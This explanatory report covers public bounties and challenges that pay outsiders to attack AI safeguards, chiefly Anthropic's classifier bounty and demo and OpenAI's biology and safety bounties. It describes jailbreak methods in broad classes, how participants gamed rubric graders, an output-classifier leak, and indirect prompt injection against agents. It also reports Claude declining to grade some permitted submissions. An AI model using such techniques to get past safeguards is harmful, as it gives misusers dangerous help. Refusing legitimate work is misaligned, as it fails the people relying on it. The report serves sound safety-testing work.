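# Public bounties and hacking challenges that invite attacks on AI safeguards

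## What does it mean to invite attacks on an AI safeguard?

Companies that build AI models sometimes pay outsiders to attack the models' safeguards. The company specifies a protective measure and what counts as beating it, then offers money to anyone who beats it and reports how. The idea comes from software security, where firms have long run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses under published rules. An attack on an AI safeguard usually involves typing a message that gets the model to give help its developer meant it to withhold, rather than breaking into a server.

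Red teaming is the security term for attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. Permission matters because probing a chatbot for harmful answers breaks the developers' usage policies, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). Both work in AI safety, and Gleave runs a non-profit that tests models for many of the large developers. Developers could remove the risk to researchers with a safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue those who stay within stated rules, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave doubt that the existing promises clearly cover this work.

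### Safeguards and classifiers

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes three kinds. System safeguards keep people who already have access to the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it. Access safeguards keep people who would misuse the system from getting access. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds working as new attacks appear.

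If a chatbot should never help anyone make a chemical weapon, the first safeguard is the developer's training of the model to refuse. This includes adversarial training, in which the developer constructs inputs that make the model misbehave, then trains it to handle them properly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method requires specific examples of failure, and that attackers keep producing new ones. Developers can't train a model against a trick they have never seen, which is much of the case for inviting attacks.

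A classifier is a separate model or a small component that reads an AI model's inputs or outputs and blocks those it scores as harmful. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that uses classifiers to check both the user's message and the model's reply. An attacker then has to get a request past the input check, get the model to comply, and get a detailed answer past the output check.

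Anthropic built these classifiers from a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution, that defines classes of permitted and forbidden content. In Anthropic's example, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. Anthropic's model Claude helped write large numbers of artificial questions and answers across all the classes. The company then varied these by translating them into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on all of them. When a new attack appears, the company can amend the constitution to cover it.

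Making a classifier stricter stops more people who want to build weapons, but it also blocks more chemistry students with harmless questions, so a developer can't simply make it as strict as possible. The filtering also takes extra computing, however strict the classifier is. Anthropic also trained its classifiers on a fixed set of harmless questions to limit how many innocent people they block.

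Account monitoring works more slowly, following users over time instead of judging one message. Developers can cut off users whose messages are repeatedly flagged, but Bengio and colleagues note that such enforcement can also hinder honest safety research. They find none of these layers reliable alone, so developers combine them, a practice that security engineers call defence in depth.

### Jailbreaks, single and universal

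A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Many jailbreaks harm almost no one, such as those that get a model to swear or to repeat information that any search engine would return.

Developers worry far more about a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most or all harmful questions in a domain, than about a single slip. Someone trying to make a weapon has to solve many problems, and a single slip helps with only part of one, while a universal jailbreak gives them a knowledgeable assistant for the whole project. A universal jailbreak can also be reused. VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks* says attackers can carry one across sessions, users and workflows. They can copy it without the weeks of work and skill that finding it may have required. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some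 universal jailbreaks transfer from one company's models to another's.

The definition of a universal jailbreak varies between programs, so a jailbreak could meet one program's test and fail another's. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* defines it as a jailbreak that consistently gets past the safety measures "across many topics". For Anthropic's public challenge, a strategy had to draw detailed answers to all eight questions on a fixed list, all about chemical weapons. OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5 set five questions.

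Organisers also have to decide what counts as an answer. A model can stop refusing and still produce vague or useless text, so they need to measure how much its answer actually helps. A common approach is rubric grading, which scores an answer by how many expected points it contains. In its public challenge, Anthropic took the expected points from the answers of one of its own models that had no safeguards. Claude compared each contestant's output with that model's answer to the same question and judged whether enough of the details matched.

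### Model weights, and why theft is a different problem

Everything so far concerns people who use a model through its developer's own service. Someone could also steal the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which determine what it produces for any given input. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, contrasts weights with the know-how behind them. Know-how is spread across people's heads, documents and chat messages, while weights are a discrete digital object that a company can keep on a few secured servers.

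A jailbroken chatbot still runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can record the conversation, close the account, and roll out a fix that protects every copy of the service at once. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can do none of this. The copy doesn't include the classifiers, which are separate from the model. It does include the effects of refusal training, but further training can remove them. The developer also can't recall the copied weights. Bengio and colleagues make these points mostly about weights that companies publish, then extend them to theft, which they think could be worse because companies generally keep their most capable models closed. They knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

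Organizers can more safely invite attacks on a chatbot's safeguard than on the protection around a model's real weights. If a contestant beats the chatbot's safeguard, the immediate damage is some text that should not exist, held by a person who has agreed to report it. Beating the protection around real weights would give the contestant the weights themselves, so a contest of that sort would need a replica, a copy of the system built for testing that holds nothing of value.

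### Four forms of invitation

A public challenge is a contest in which anyone can try to break a named safeguard within a set time. The standard example is Anthropic's week-long classifier challenge in February 2025.

Invitation-only bounties have fewer participants but give the organiser more control. Anthropic has run one with HackerOne, a company that manages bounties. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme. Applicants submit a short application with their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

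Outsiders tend to misread standing public bounties, which stay open all year. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't qualify for its bounty on conventional security flaws. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI sends people who find them to its private campaigns. OpenAI's public bounties can still pay large sums. Pogorelec (2026) reported in November that exceptional critical findings could now earn $172,000 with bonuses.

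Third-party competitions put many developers' models on one platform. Gray Swan, a security start-up in Pittsburgh, relaunched its Arena in October 2026 with prize money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Its opening contest concerned indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or forum post that an AI agent will come across while doing a task. This attack is related to the jailbreak, but the user is the victim rather than the attacker.

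| Form and example | Who may enter | Target | What earns money | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public challenge:** Anthropic's classifier demo, February 2025 | Anyone | A demonstration system, separate from the live product | First to get answers to all eight questions: $10,000. First to do it with a universal jailbreak: $20,000 | Anthropic, which published a general account |
| **Invitation-only bounty:** OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program, since July 2026 | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts and who sign a non-disclosure agreement | OpenAI's frontier models (Anthropic has used an unreleased system) | A universal jailbreak of a preset biosafety challenge: $50,000. Smaller sums, at OpenAI's discretion, for partial wins | OpenAI; the agreement binds participants to silence |
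| **Standing public bug bounty:** OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, since March 2026 | Any outside researcher | Live products | Reliable hijacking of a user's agent, exposure of proprietary information, ways around account controls; jailbreaks earn nothing | OpenAI's safety and security teams, which sort the reports |
| **Third-party competition:** Gray Swan's Arena, October 2026 | Anyone | Several developers' models, with their safeguards on, in simulated environments | Successful attacks, from a pool of $300,000 | Gray Swan, which hosts and monitors the tests |

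Some programs don't fit neatly into these categories. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for the developers, sometimes on models without safeguards, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements. These are closer to invitation-only bounties. Anthropic has an open channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks that pays nothing, so it is a kind of invitation but not a bounty.

### What the dispute is about

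The argument for inviting attacks is that weaknesses exist whether or not anyone looks for them, and the defender would rather be the first to hear about them. A paid channel also gives people an alternative to selling or publishing what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's own worry that, without one, somebody with a working jailbreak might sell it on a black market. Others post jailbreaks on social media before any fix exists, where people with bad intentions can find them.

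However, offering a prize publicly signals that a particular safeguard is worth attacking. It gives people a reason to practise, and they keep what they learn after the contest ends. Their methods also spread through published results or conversations among contestants.

Some effects of inviting attacks can be seen as both benefits and drawbacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute broadly welcomed bounties for safeguard bypasses and hoped, among other things, that they would let researchers practise their skills. A critic could call that a drawback. Gray Swan's relaunched Arena, for example, offers beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route into paid testing work, which increases the number of people who can test models and also the number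 who can break them. The two agencies also warned that sorting through the reports could take a lot of staff time, and they left open how public such programmes should be.

The central question is whether the defender learns more from an invited attack than other attackers do. Two older ideas from security underlie the disagreement.

Security through obscurity means relying on attackers not knowing how a defence works. Computer security experts mostly scorn it, while the military mostly depends on it. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tries to explain this difference by asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The open-source practice of publishing everything makes sense when disclosure mainly helps defenders, and military secrecy makes sense when it mainly helps attackers. Disclosure can also help both a good deal, which is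 the difficult case, or make little difference to either.

Swire argues that whether secrecy helps a defender often depends on how many tries the attacker gets. A hidden trap works well against the first assault on a base, but secrecy works badly for a firewall that anyone can probe a thousand times with little effort, because the attacker learns something from each probe. A public chatbot is much more like the firewall, although a developer can ban accounts that probe too much, which makes each try risky. A contest with a safe harbour removes that risk. How widely a weakness becomes known then depends on the form of the invitation. Under a bounty with a non-disclosure agreement, it may be known only to the developer and the finder, while a public challenge with published results reveals at least its outline to everyone.

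The other idea is target-painting, which means drawing attackers to a system by advertising its strength or inviting attacks on it. The worry is about attention, and it would remain even if no secrets leaked. Openness need not attract attackers, though. In a model built by two Harvard researchers and reported by eWEEK, companies that share data about the attacks they suffer become less attractive targets. However, the model concerns sharing data about past attacks, which is different from inviting new ones.

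How much a prize increases attacks on a safeguard also depends on whether people were already attacking it. Criminals were getting around the safeguards of the best-known chatbots before anyone offered to pay for it, but a classifier that exists only in a demonstration has no attackers until someone announces it.

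## What happened when Anthropic paid people to break its classifiers?

Anthropic's two invitations to attack its constitutional classifiers are the best documented: a private bounty announced in August 2024 and a public demo in February 2025. Nobody fully beat the classifiers during the two-month bounty, while four entrants beat the public version within a week. But the later system was much closer to something people could use. The earlier one had refused so many harmless requests that Anthropic could hardly have released it.

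### The private bounty

Paying outsiders to find this kind of flaw was unusual at the time. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. However, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* explained that the company already paid invited researchers, through HackerOne, for finding safety problems in its released models. The new bounty covered safeguards that Anthropic hadn't released yet and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

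About 800 people applied. They described their experience with jailbreaks and answered some open-ended questions, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model scored their answers from one to five for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited the highest scorers and six people it had found by other routes, 405 in all. They ranged from university professors and full-time bug hunters to keen beginners. The ethics score depended on what applicants wrote about themselves, so it would have done little to screen out people who lied carefully.

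Anthropic counted 183 people, fewer than half of those invited, as active. To qualify, they only had to send at least 15 messages and trigger the classifiers at least three times.

Participants attacked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by a prototype of the classifiers. They had to get the model to answer all ten questions on a list about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had chosen questions that were themselves safe to circulate. It also described the system's architecture to participants, so it wasn't relying on keeping the design secret.

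### How Anthropic graded the answers

Anthropic graded each participant's answer against a rubric. It took the rubric's points from the answers of unguarded models, which it had trained to help with any request, including harmful ones. A language model then counted how many of those points the participant's answer contained.

An answer passed if that count was at least half the average for the unguarded models' own answers. For example, if a rubric listed twelve points and the unguarded answers contained ten of them on average, a participant's answer would need at least five to pass.

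The contest tested the safeguard, so it makes sense to compare answers with an unguarded model's instead of with a perfect score. If the model would answer poorly even without safeguards, a poor answer isn't evidence that the classifiers worked. The half-detail threshold favored the attackers, since half the steps of a difficult procedure may be useless. Anthropic therefore also reported how many answers were about as detailed as the unguarded model's.

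Participants sent their reports to HackerOne, whose staff used Claude to grade them. Participants learned which of their answers had passed but not the scores, and for most of the programme they could revise and resubmit a report once. They also had to supply the message ID numbers. If a report passed on at least two questions, Anthropic looked up the original exchanges and graded them again, so nobody could get paid for an answer written somewhere else.

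### What the participants managed

HackerOne received 113 reports. Anthropic excluded 28 from its analysis because they were inapplicable, off topic or replaced by a newer version. No report passed on all ten questions.

Some participants came fairly close. Nine reports succeeded on more than six questions at the half-detail threshold. At the stricter standard, no single report succeeded on more than five, and the most successful participant reached six when all their reports were combined. Combining reports is a sensible test because a real attacker can use different tricks for different questions.

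The questions also differed a lot in difficulty. Only four reports contained a passing answer to the hardest one, while more than 30 did for the easiest. The result therefore depended partly on which questions were chosen. Somebody might well have found a "universal" jailbreak if all ten questions had been like the easiest one, but nobody would have come close if they had all been like the hardest. Anthropic advises choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

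The "thousands of hours" of red teaming in the paper's title is an estimate. Anthropic divided its usage logs into blocks of time and counted a participant as working during any block in which they sent a message. It set the block length so that the totals matched the hours 69 participants had reported in a survey. This gave 4,720 hours (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417), or roughly 26 hours per active participant. The "over 3,000 hours" that Anthropic usually quotes is the bottom of that interval. Anthropic warns that participants may have overstated their hours, which would make the estimate too high.

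The more serious problem with the result is that the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. A filter that refuses that much will block most attacks too. Anthropic had deliberately made the prototype strict and admits that the refusal rate was impractical.

### The public demo

For the next round, Anthropic used a much less restrictive system. It greatly expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds at which the classifiers block content, and built the classifiers from a smaller and cheaper model. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, Anthropic found that the new classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. People with harmless questions about chemistry noticed the classifiers more.

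That figure isn't directly comparable with the prototype's 44%, because the new system guarded only against chemical weapons. When Anthropic tried the improved method on the prototype's wider range of subjects, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, still far below 44%.

Before opening the demo, Anthropic tested the new system on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. But the attempts were mostly known kinds of attack and recombinations of them, and Anthropic wanted to see what people would come up with.

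The demo opened on 3 February 2025, with its eight questions arranged as the levels of a game. Anthropic offered no prize until 5 February, when it added the $10,000 and $20,000 prizes.

Anthropic's headline figures are 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. According to a footnote in Anthropic's account, these figures cover only people who passed at least one question. In total, 13,960 people tried the demo, in more than 800,000 chats and for an estimated 10,000 hours or more. The smaller group is the better measure of skilled effort, but it leaves out any skilled person who tried hard and passed no questions.

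Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh, the first being Valen Tagliabue. The Decoder (2025) reported the announcement by Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, on 9 February. Leike added that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. By the time the demo closed the next day, the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova had found one.

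We can't tell from the published figures how much extra work the universal jailbreak took. Leike reported about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours of effort up to the first success, and Anthropic later reported almost the same numbers for the whole week.

Anthropic judged a third entrant's method to be borderline universal because it needed considerable changes from one question to the next. The remaining winners, including Tagliabue, used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the two advertised prizes and added $25,000 it hadn't promised for the two winners who had missed them, bringing the total to $55,000.

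### Faults outside the classifiers

Both rounds turned up weaknesses that had little to do with how well the classifiers recognised harmful text.

One report in the private bounty at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic investigated and found a mistake in the software around the classifiers. The output classifier was supposed to cut an answer off as soon as it detected something harmful, but participants could receive up to 128 more tokens (the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time). This is around a hundred words, which can be enough to convey harmful information.

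Anthropic didn't count the report against the classifiers, which is reasonable in a paper about how well classifiers work. But attackers can exploit a failure in any part of a system, and for a while the system people were attacking had a flaw serious enough to look like a universal jailbreak. Anthropic sensibly concluded that developers should invite attacks on the whole installation as well as on the classifier. The episode is also a good argument for bounties in general, since the company's own testing had missed the mistake.

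On the first day of the public demo, VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reported that a bug in the interface let people move up through the levels without jailbreaking the model. The bug leaked no dangerous answers, but it meant that a screenshot of someone on a high level didn't prove they had achieved a jailbreak.

Grading caused trouble in both rounds. Anthropic found that participants behind the most successful reports in the private bounty had mostly exploited the grading instead of breaking the defence. Some reworded the questions to sound harmless and got answers about a related, harmless subject that shared key points with the rubric. Others got the model to write long answers, which hit more of the rubric's points. When Anthropic's staff read the high-scoring answers, they found many that nobody could have used to make anything.

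Another test gives some support for this. Anthropic gave a random tenth of the prompts from the bounty to a model with no safeguards. It produced a passing answer only about 16% of the time, probably because participants had changed the questions so much that they no longer asked for the harmful information. Ordinary refusal training reduced the rate to about 14%, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. So disguising a question well enough to get it past a classifier often ruins the question, which provides some protection.

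Anthropic concluded that attackers target the weakest part of a system, which in this case was the grading. But participants were paid once an answer passed the half-detail threshold and earned nothing extra for improving it, so they had no reason to continue. Anthropic concedes that bigger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. The scarcity of fully detailed answers therefore reflects the payment rules as well as the strength of the classifiers.

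In the public demo, the grader made a different kind of mistake. Anthropic found that Claude, which did the grading, had declined to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. The refusals probably came from Claude's own safety training, since Anthropic's proposed remedy included grading with a model that lacked such training.

These refusals probably didn't change who won. Most people who got one ran the grader again. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different result on a second grading, and it regraded the work of the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth. The check was worthwhile because, in a contest with eight levels and only four winners, a few grading decisions can change who wins.

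### Was the demo easier than a real attack?

Anthropic thought the challenge was easier than a real attack, partly because the grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough. They could try a hundred variations in an afternoon and keep the ones that worked. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon would have to test the model's instructions by following them, which is slow, difficult and dangerous.

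The other reason is that Anthropic didn't change the defence during the week of the demo, so that everyone would be attacking the same system. On a live service, it could watch for users who kept setting off the classifiers, investigate them, and update the classifiers when it found a weakness. In the demo, participants could fail thousands of times without losing their access or finding the next day that their best idea had stopped working.

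Both points are fair, but the first applies mainly to attackers who know little chemistry. A trained chemist can often tell a good answer from a bad one by reading it. This limits the comparison but doesn't undermine it, because Anthropic's classifiers are meant mostly to stop novices from gaining an expert's abilities.

How much the second point matters depends on how often the winners triggered the classifiers. Monitoring would probably have caught them if they did so thousands of times before succeeding, but it might not have if they worked out most of their method elsewhere and arrived with it nearly finished. Anthropic's published results don't include a count of these triggers.

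The demo was also harder than a real attack in some ways. Participants had one week, while a real attacker can take months. They had to get answers to all eight questions on someone else's list, while a real attacker needs only the answers missing from their own plan. The entrants were also all people willing to show Anthropic their methods. Anthropic made a similar point about the private bounty, whose participants were only a subset of the people who might attack such a system.

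The arrangement had one clear advantage for Anthropic over waiting for real attacks, which was that Anthropic could see all the attempts, including failures that came close. Each participant saw only their own attempts and whether they had passed. Everyone else got a published summary, which named the successful methods in broad classes such as role-play and encoded text.

### Should only universal jailbreaks count?

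Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a well-known blog about AI, said on the day the demo opened that he was disappointed Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He thought a partial jailbreak, one that worked on only some of the questions, would still have shown worrying gaps in the protection.

He has a point about how Anthropic presented the result. "No universal jailbreak" sounds like "no success", yet more than 30 reports had succeeded on the easiest question. However, Anthropic did reward partial successes in the private bounty, paying according to the number of questions answered, and it published the results for each question. The objection fits the public demo better, since the advertised prizes there went only to people who passed all eight levels.

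Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it worries most about novices. Novices can't check the model's answers, so they need a jailbreak that works reliably. They also need specific instructions, since general knowledge is already in textbooks, and help with most steps of a long procedure, which a partial jailbreak doesn't give.

The company illustrates this with a simple calculation. Suppose that a procedure has many steps and that the attacker has to complete all of them. A fully detailed answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step, and a half-detailed answer gives a 50% chance. Anthropic then assumes, from the record of its best participant, that the attacker gets a fully detailed answer for 60% of the steps and a half-detailed one for the other 40%. The average chance per step is

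0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77.

The difference between 77% and 95% success per step compounds. Over 50 steps, an attacker succeeds with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%, against an unguarded model and 0.77^50, or about two in a million, against the guarded one. Anthropic's own simulation of this compounding gave a median reduction of about 100,000-fold.

The calculation explains why a few gaps might not matter much, but the exact number isn't reliable, as Anthropic acknowledges. The steps of a real procedure aren't independent, and people who fail at one can ask more questions and try again. A single retry at each step would change the result greatly. The calculation also assumes that the attacker needs the AI's help with every step. Someone who already knows 45 of the 50 steps needs only five answers, so a partial jailbreak may be enough.

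The kind of harm a safeguard is meant to prevent also matters. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, but in computer security a single good answer is sometimes enough to do damage. This became a public dispute in June 2026, over Anthropic's model Fable 5. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, officials learned that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, apparently to extract information useful for cyberattacks. The US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic responded by cutting off all public access.

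Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* draws the same distinction between universal and narrow jailbreaks as the company did in 2025. It argues that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, and that the jailbreak at issue was narrow because the demonstration Anthropic reviewed found only a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Anthropic also argues that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over them would stop almost all new releases. CNAS considers the jailbreak's severity still contested.

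Willison (2026) thought the ban was absurd, even though he had wanted narrow jailbreaks to count. He agreed with Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the government's report and concluded that the model was doing ordinary defensive work. So it's possible to think that partial jailbreaks matter but that this one didn't, if one judges a jailbreak by what the attacker gained.

In July, Anthropic published a draft framework for grading jailbreaks by severity, after complaining that the industry had no agreed way to describe how bad one was. The framework considers how much capability a jailbreak gives the attacker, how broad that capability is, how easily someone could turn the jailbreak into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it (Quartz, 2026). The second criterion is roughly universality. A narrow jailbreak can now rate as severe on the other three, which largely addresses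 Willison's original complaint.

### What the work paid

Dividing the money by the estimated hours gives a rough idea of what Anthropic paid for all this effort.

| Round and people counted | Total paid | Estimated hours | Average pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private bounty, all participants | $95,000 | 4,720 (3,242 to 7,417) | About $20 ($13 to $29) |
| Public demo, the 339 who passed a question | $55,000 | 3,700 | About $15 |
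| Public demo, everyone who tried it | $55,000 | Over 10,000 | Under $5.50 |

Few participants earned the average payout. In the public demo, four entries won all the money, and the other 335 people who had passed at least one question got nothing. The private bounty spread its money more widely because it also paid for partial successes. Anthropic hasn't published what each person received, but it analysed only 85 reports, so at least 98 of the 183 active participants had no report analysed. Most of those people probably earned nothing, apart from $50 if they answered the survey about their hours. Survey payments made up almost $3,000 of the $95,000.

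This is closer to a lottery than a wage. Money can't have been everyone's main reason for taking part, since the public demo ran for two days before any prize was offered. Some people presumably came for the puzzle or the reputation, and a few may have hoped that winning would lead to paid work.

The challenge was cheap for Anthropic. The two rounds cost $150,000 in payments and brought in over 8,000 hours of work, not counting the time of the thousands of people who never passed a question. Anthropic also had to cover HackerOne's fees, computing and staff time, but hasn't disclosed those costs. Asanova, one of the two people behind the universal jailbreak, told HackerOne that the challenge showed a "high return on investment". She had just won a prize, and HackerOne makes money from such programmes, but the figures support her claim. For its next private round, on newer classifiers, Anthropic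 raised the top reward to $25,000.

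## Who may take part, what is paid, and what may they tell?

The $25,000 round took place in May 2025, and Anthropic again chose who could enter. The company brought back people from the 2024 bounty, took applications from others with experience of finding jailbreaks, and gave participants early access to updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). The round closed on 18 May. Four days later Anthropic moved the participants into a new invitation-only programme with no announced end date, which covers the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and any other safety systems it may develop.

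Anthropic's August 2024 announcement, which Blockchain News reposted, presented invitation-only entry as a first phase, with a broader programme to follow. The public demo of February 2025 was broader, but it lasted a week. Anthropic has since opened two channels for reporting jailbreaks, but it advertises no reward through either.

Through one channel, open since May 2025, people can report universal jailbreaks for biological threats that they find on social media or other public forums. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, the form includes a test question that the jailbreak must get the model to answer, and Anthropic promises only to contact the person who submitted it within seven days if the jailbreak works. The other channel, which Anthropic launched on HackerOne after its dispute with the US government,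 takes reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also announced a new team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

A channel for reporting jailbreaks seen in public can't work like a bounty. A non-disclosure agreement would protect very little once a jailbreak is on social media, and it's unclear whom Anthropic should pay, because the person who reports a jailbreak may not have devised it.

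The invitation-only programme has raised its payments. By mid-2026 it paid up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a preset list of biological questions, according to the same essay. Entrants have to show relevant experience and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI vetted the participants in its biology bounties of 2025 and 2026. In July 2025 it invited attacks on ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get ten biology and chemistry questions answered with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. Applicants had twelve days to send their name, affiliation, track record and a 150-word plan. OpenAI also invited people from its own list of trusted biology testers.

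OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes that September, but added the condition that the winning prompt had to work without setting off OpenAI's moderation. This brings the test closer to a real attack than Anthropic's demo, where entrants could set off the classifiers thousands of times and still win. But the condition applies only to the winning prompt, and the announcement sets no limit on how many times a contestant may set off the moderation while working towards it.

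In April 2026 the target was GPT-5.5, and only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize, dropped the $10,000 one, and reduced the ten questions to five. Other things being equal, fewer questions make a universal jailbreak easier. A prompt with an independent 80% chance on each question would clear all ten about 11% of the time and all five about 33% of the time. The five questions may have been harder than the ten, however.

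On 9 July 2026, OpenAI made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. The higher reward also applied to GPT-5.5 until testing on that model ended on 27 July. That left GPT-5.6 as the only target, with later models to follow. Applicants no longer have to submit a plan, and those who had applied for the GPT-5.5 round didn't need to reapply.

With a standing programme, OpenAI doesn't have to recruit testers again for each model. OpenAI didn't explain the higher reward. Universal jailbreaks may have become harder to find, or $25,000 may have attracted too few skilled testers. Such testers have other ways to earn money, and because only a complete success wins the prize, they could work for a month and earn nothing.

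### Safety bounties and security bounties

The largest sums are for security flaws rather than safety problems with models. When OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in 2023, it asked people not to submit safety problems with its models. It explained, in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, that these are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and that investigating them takes a lot of specialist research.

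A jailbreak can be harder to fix than an ordinary software flaw. If a flaw lets a stranger read other people's chats, an engineer can find the faulty code, repair it and check that the repair works. But the weakness behind a jailbreak lies somewhere in what the model or its classifier learned, and a fix may also block harmless requests or miss a slightly different version of the attack.

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, covers some cases that fall between the two. For example, it pays people who find ways to hijack a user's agent with planted instructions or to evade account bans. Someone who reaches data or features beyond their permissions should report to the security bounty instead, though the two teams can pass reports to each other. OpenAI may also reward a flaw outside the listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and has a discrete fix, which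 is a softer version of the 2023 test.

An agent hijacking has to work at least half the time to qualify. A reviewer needs to see the attack succeed, which can take several tries because models answer with some randomness. For a 90% chance of seeing at least one success, the reviewer needs four tries if the attack works half the time, but 22 if it works a tenth of the time.

The Effective Altruism Forum essay calls this threshold far too high, arguing that a terrorist group would need a jailbreak to work only once. That example doesn't fit well, because OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this bounty. The objection is stronger for the hijacked agents. An attacker who plants instructions on a page that 100,000 agents visit could hijack a thousand of them with an attack that works 1% of the time. However, according to a rule quoted in the essay, OpenAI accepts less reliable attacks if their impact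 is high and the researcher shows that they weren't a fluke.

The two OpenAI bounties also differ in pay. Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT, put the top safety reward at $7,500, while the security bounty paid up to $100,000. ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* reported that OpenAI raised the security maximum from $20,000 to that level in March 2025.

Pogorelec reports that the base payment for an exceptional finding is still at most $100,000, and that the rest of the November 2026 figure of $172,000 comes from bonuses for well-written reports and for loyalty to the programme. The base payment for an ordinary critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT is up to $30,000. For most researchers, the more important change is that the midpoints of the payment ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. *OpenAI Expands AI Security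 Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also planning a security sprint with outside researchers.

Maximum rewards are a poor guide to what people actually receive. When the Forum essay appeared, OpenAI's listing for the safety bounty showed six rewarded reports in total and an average payment over the previous three months of $250, the minimum reward. The essay favours the explanation that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but it also considers that too few people knew about the bounty or that OpenAI was reading its rules narrowly to save money. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejected or why, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The essay also dates the programme from July 2025, eight months before OpenAI launched it publicly. Six rewards would be few for most of a year but unremarkable for the first months of a public programme.

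Google has a similar policy. It pays up to $20,000 for flaws in its AI products, according to the same essay, including agents taking harmful actions, leaks of users' private information, and theft of a model's complete parameters. It pays nothing for getting a model to produce forbidden content. Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its public security bounty, but provides an email address for reporting them.

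| Programme | Since | Who may enter | Top reward | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty Program | July 2026 | Vetted applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's invitation-only jailbreak bounty | May 2025 | Vetted applicants and invited researchers | $35,000 for a universal jailbreak (mid-2026) | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | July 2026 | Security researchers, through HackerOne | None advertised | No terms in the announcement |
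| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | March 2026 | Any outside researcher | $7,500; jailbreaks excluded | No terms in the announcement |
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | April 2023, new rates November 2026 | Any outside researcher | $172,000 with bonuses; jailbreaks excluded | Silence until there is a fix, then an agreed timetable |
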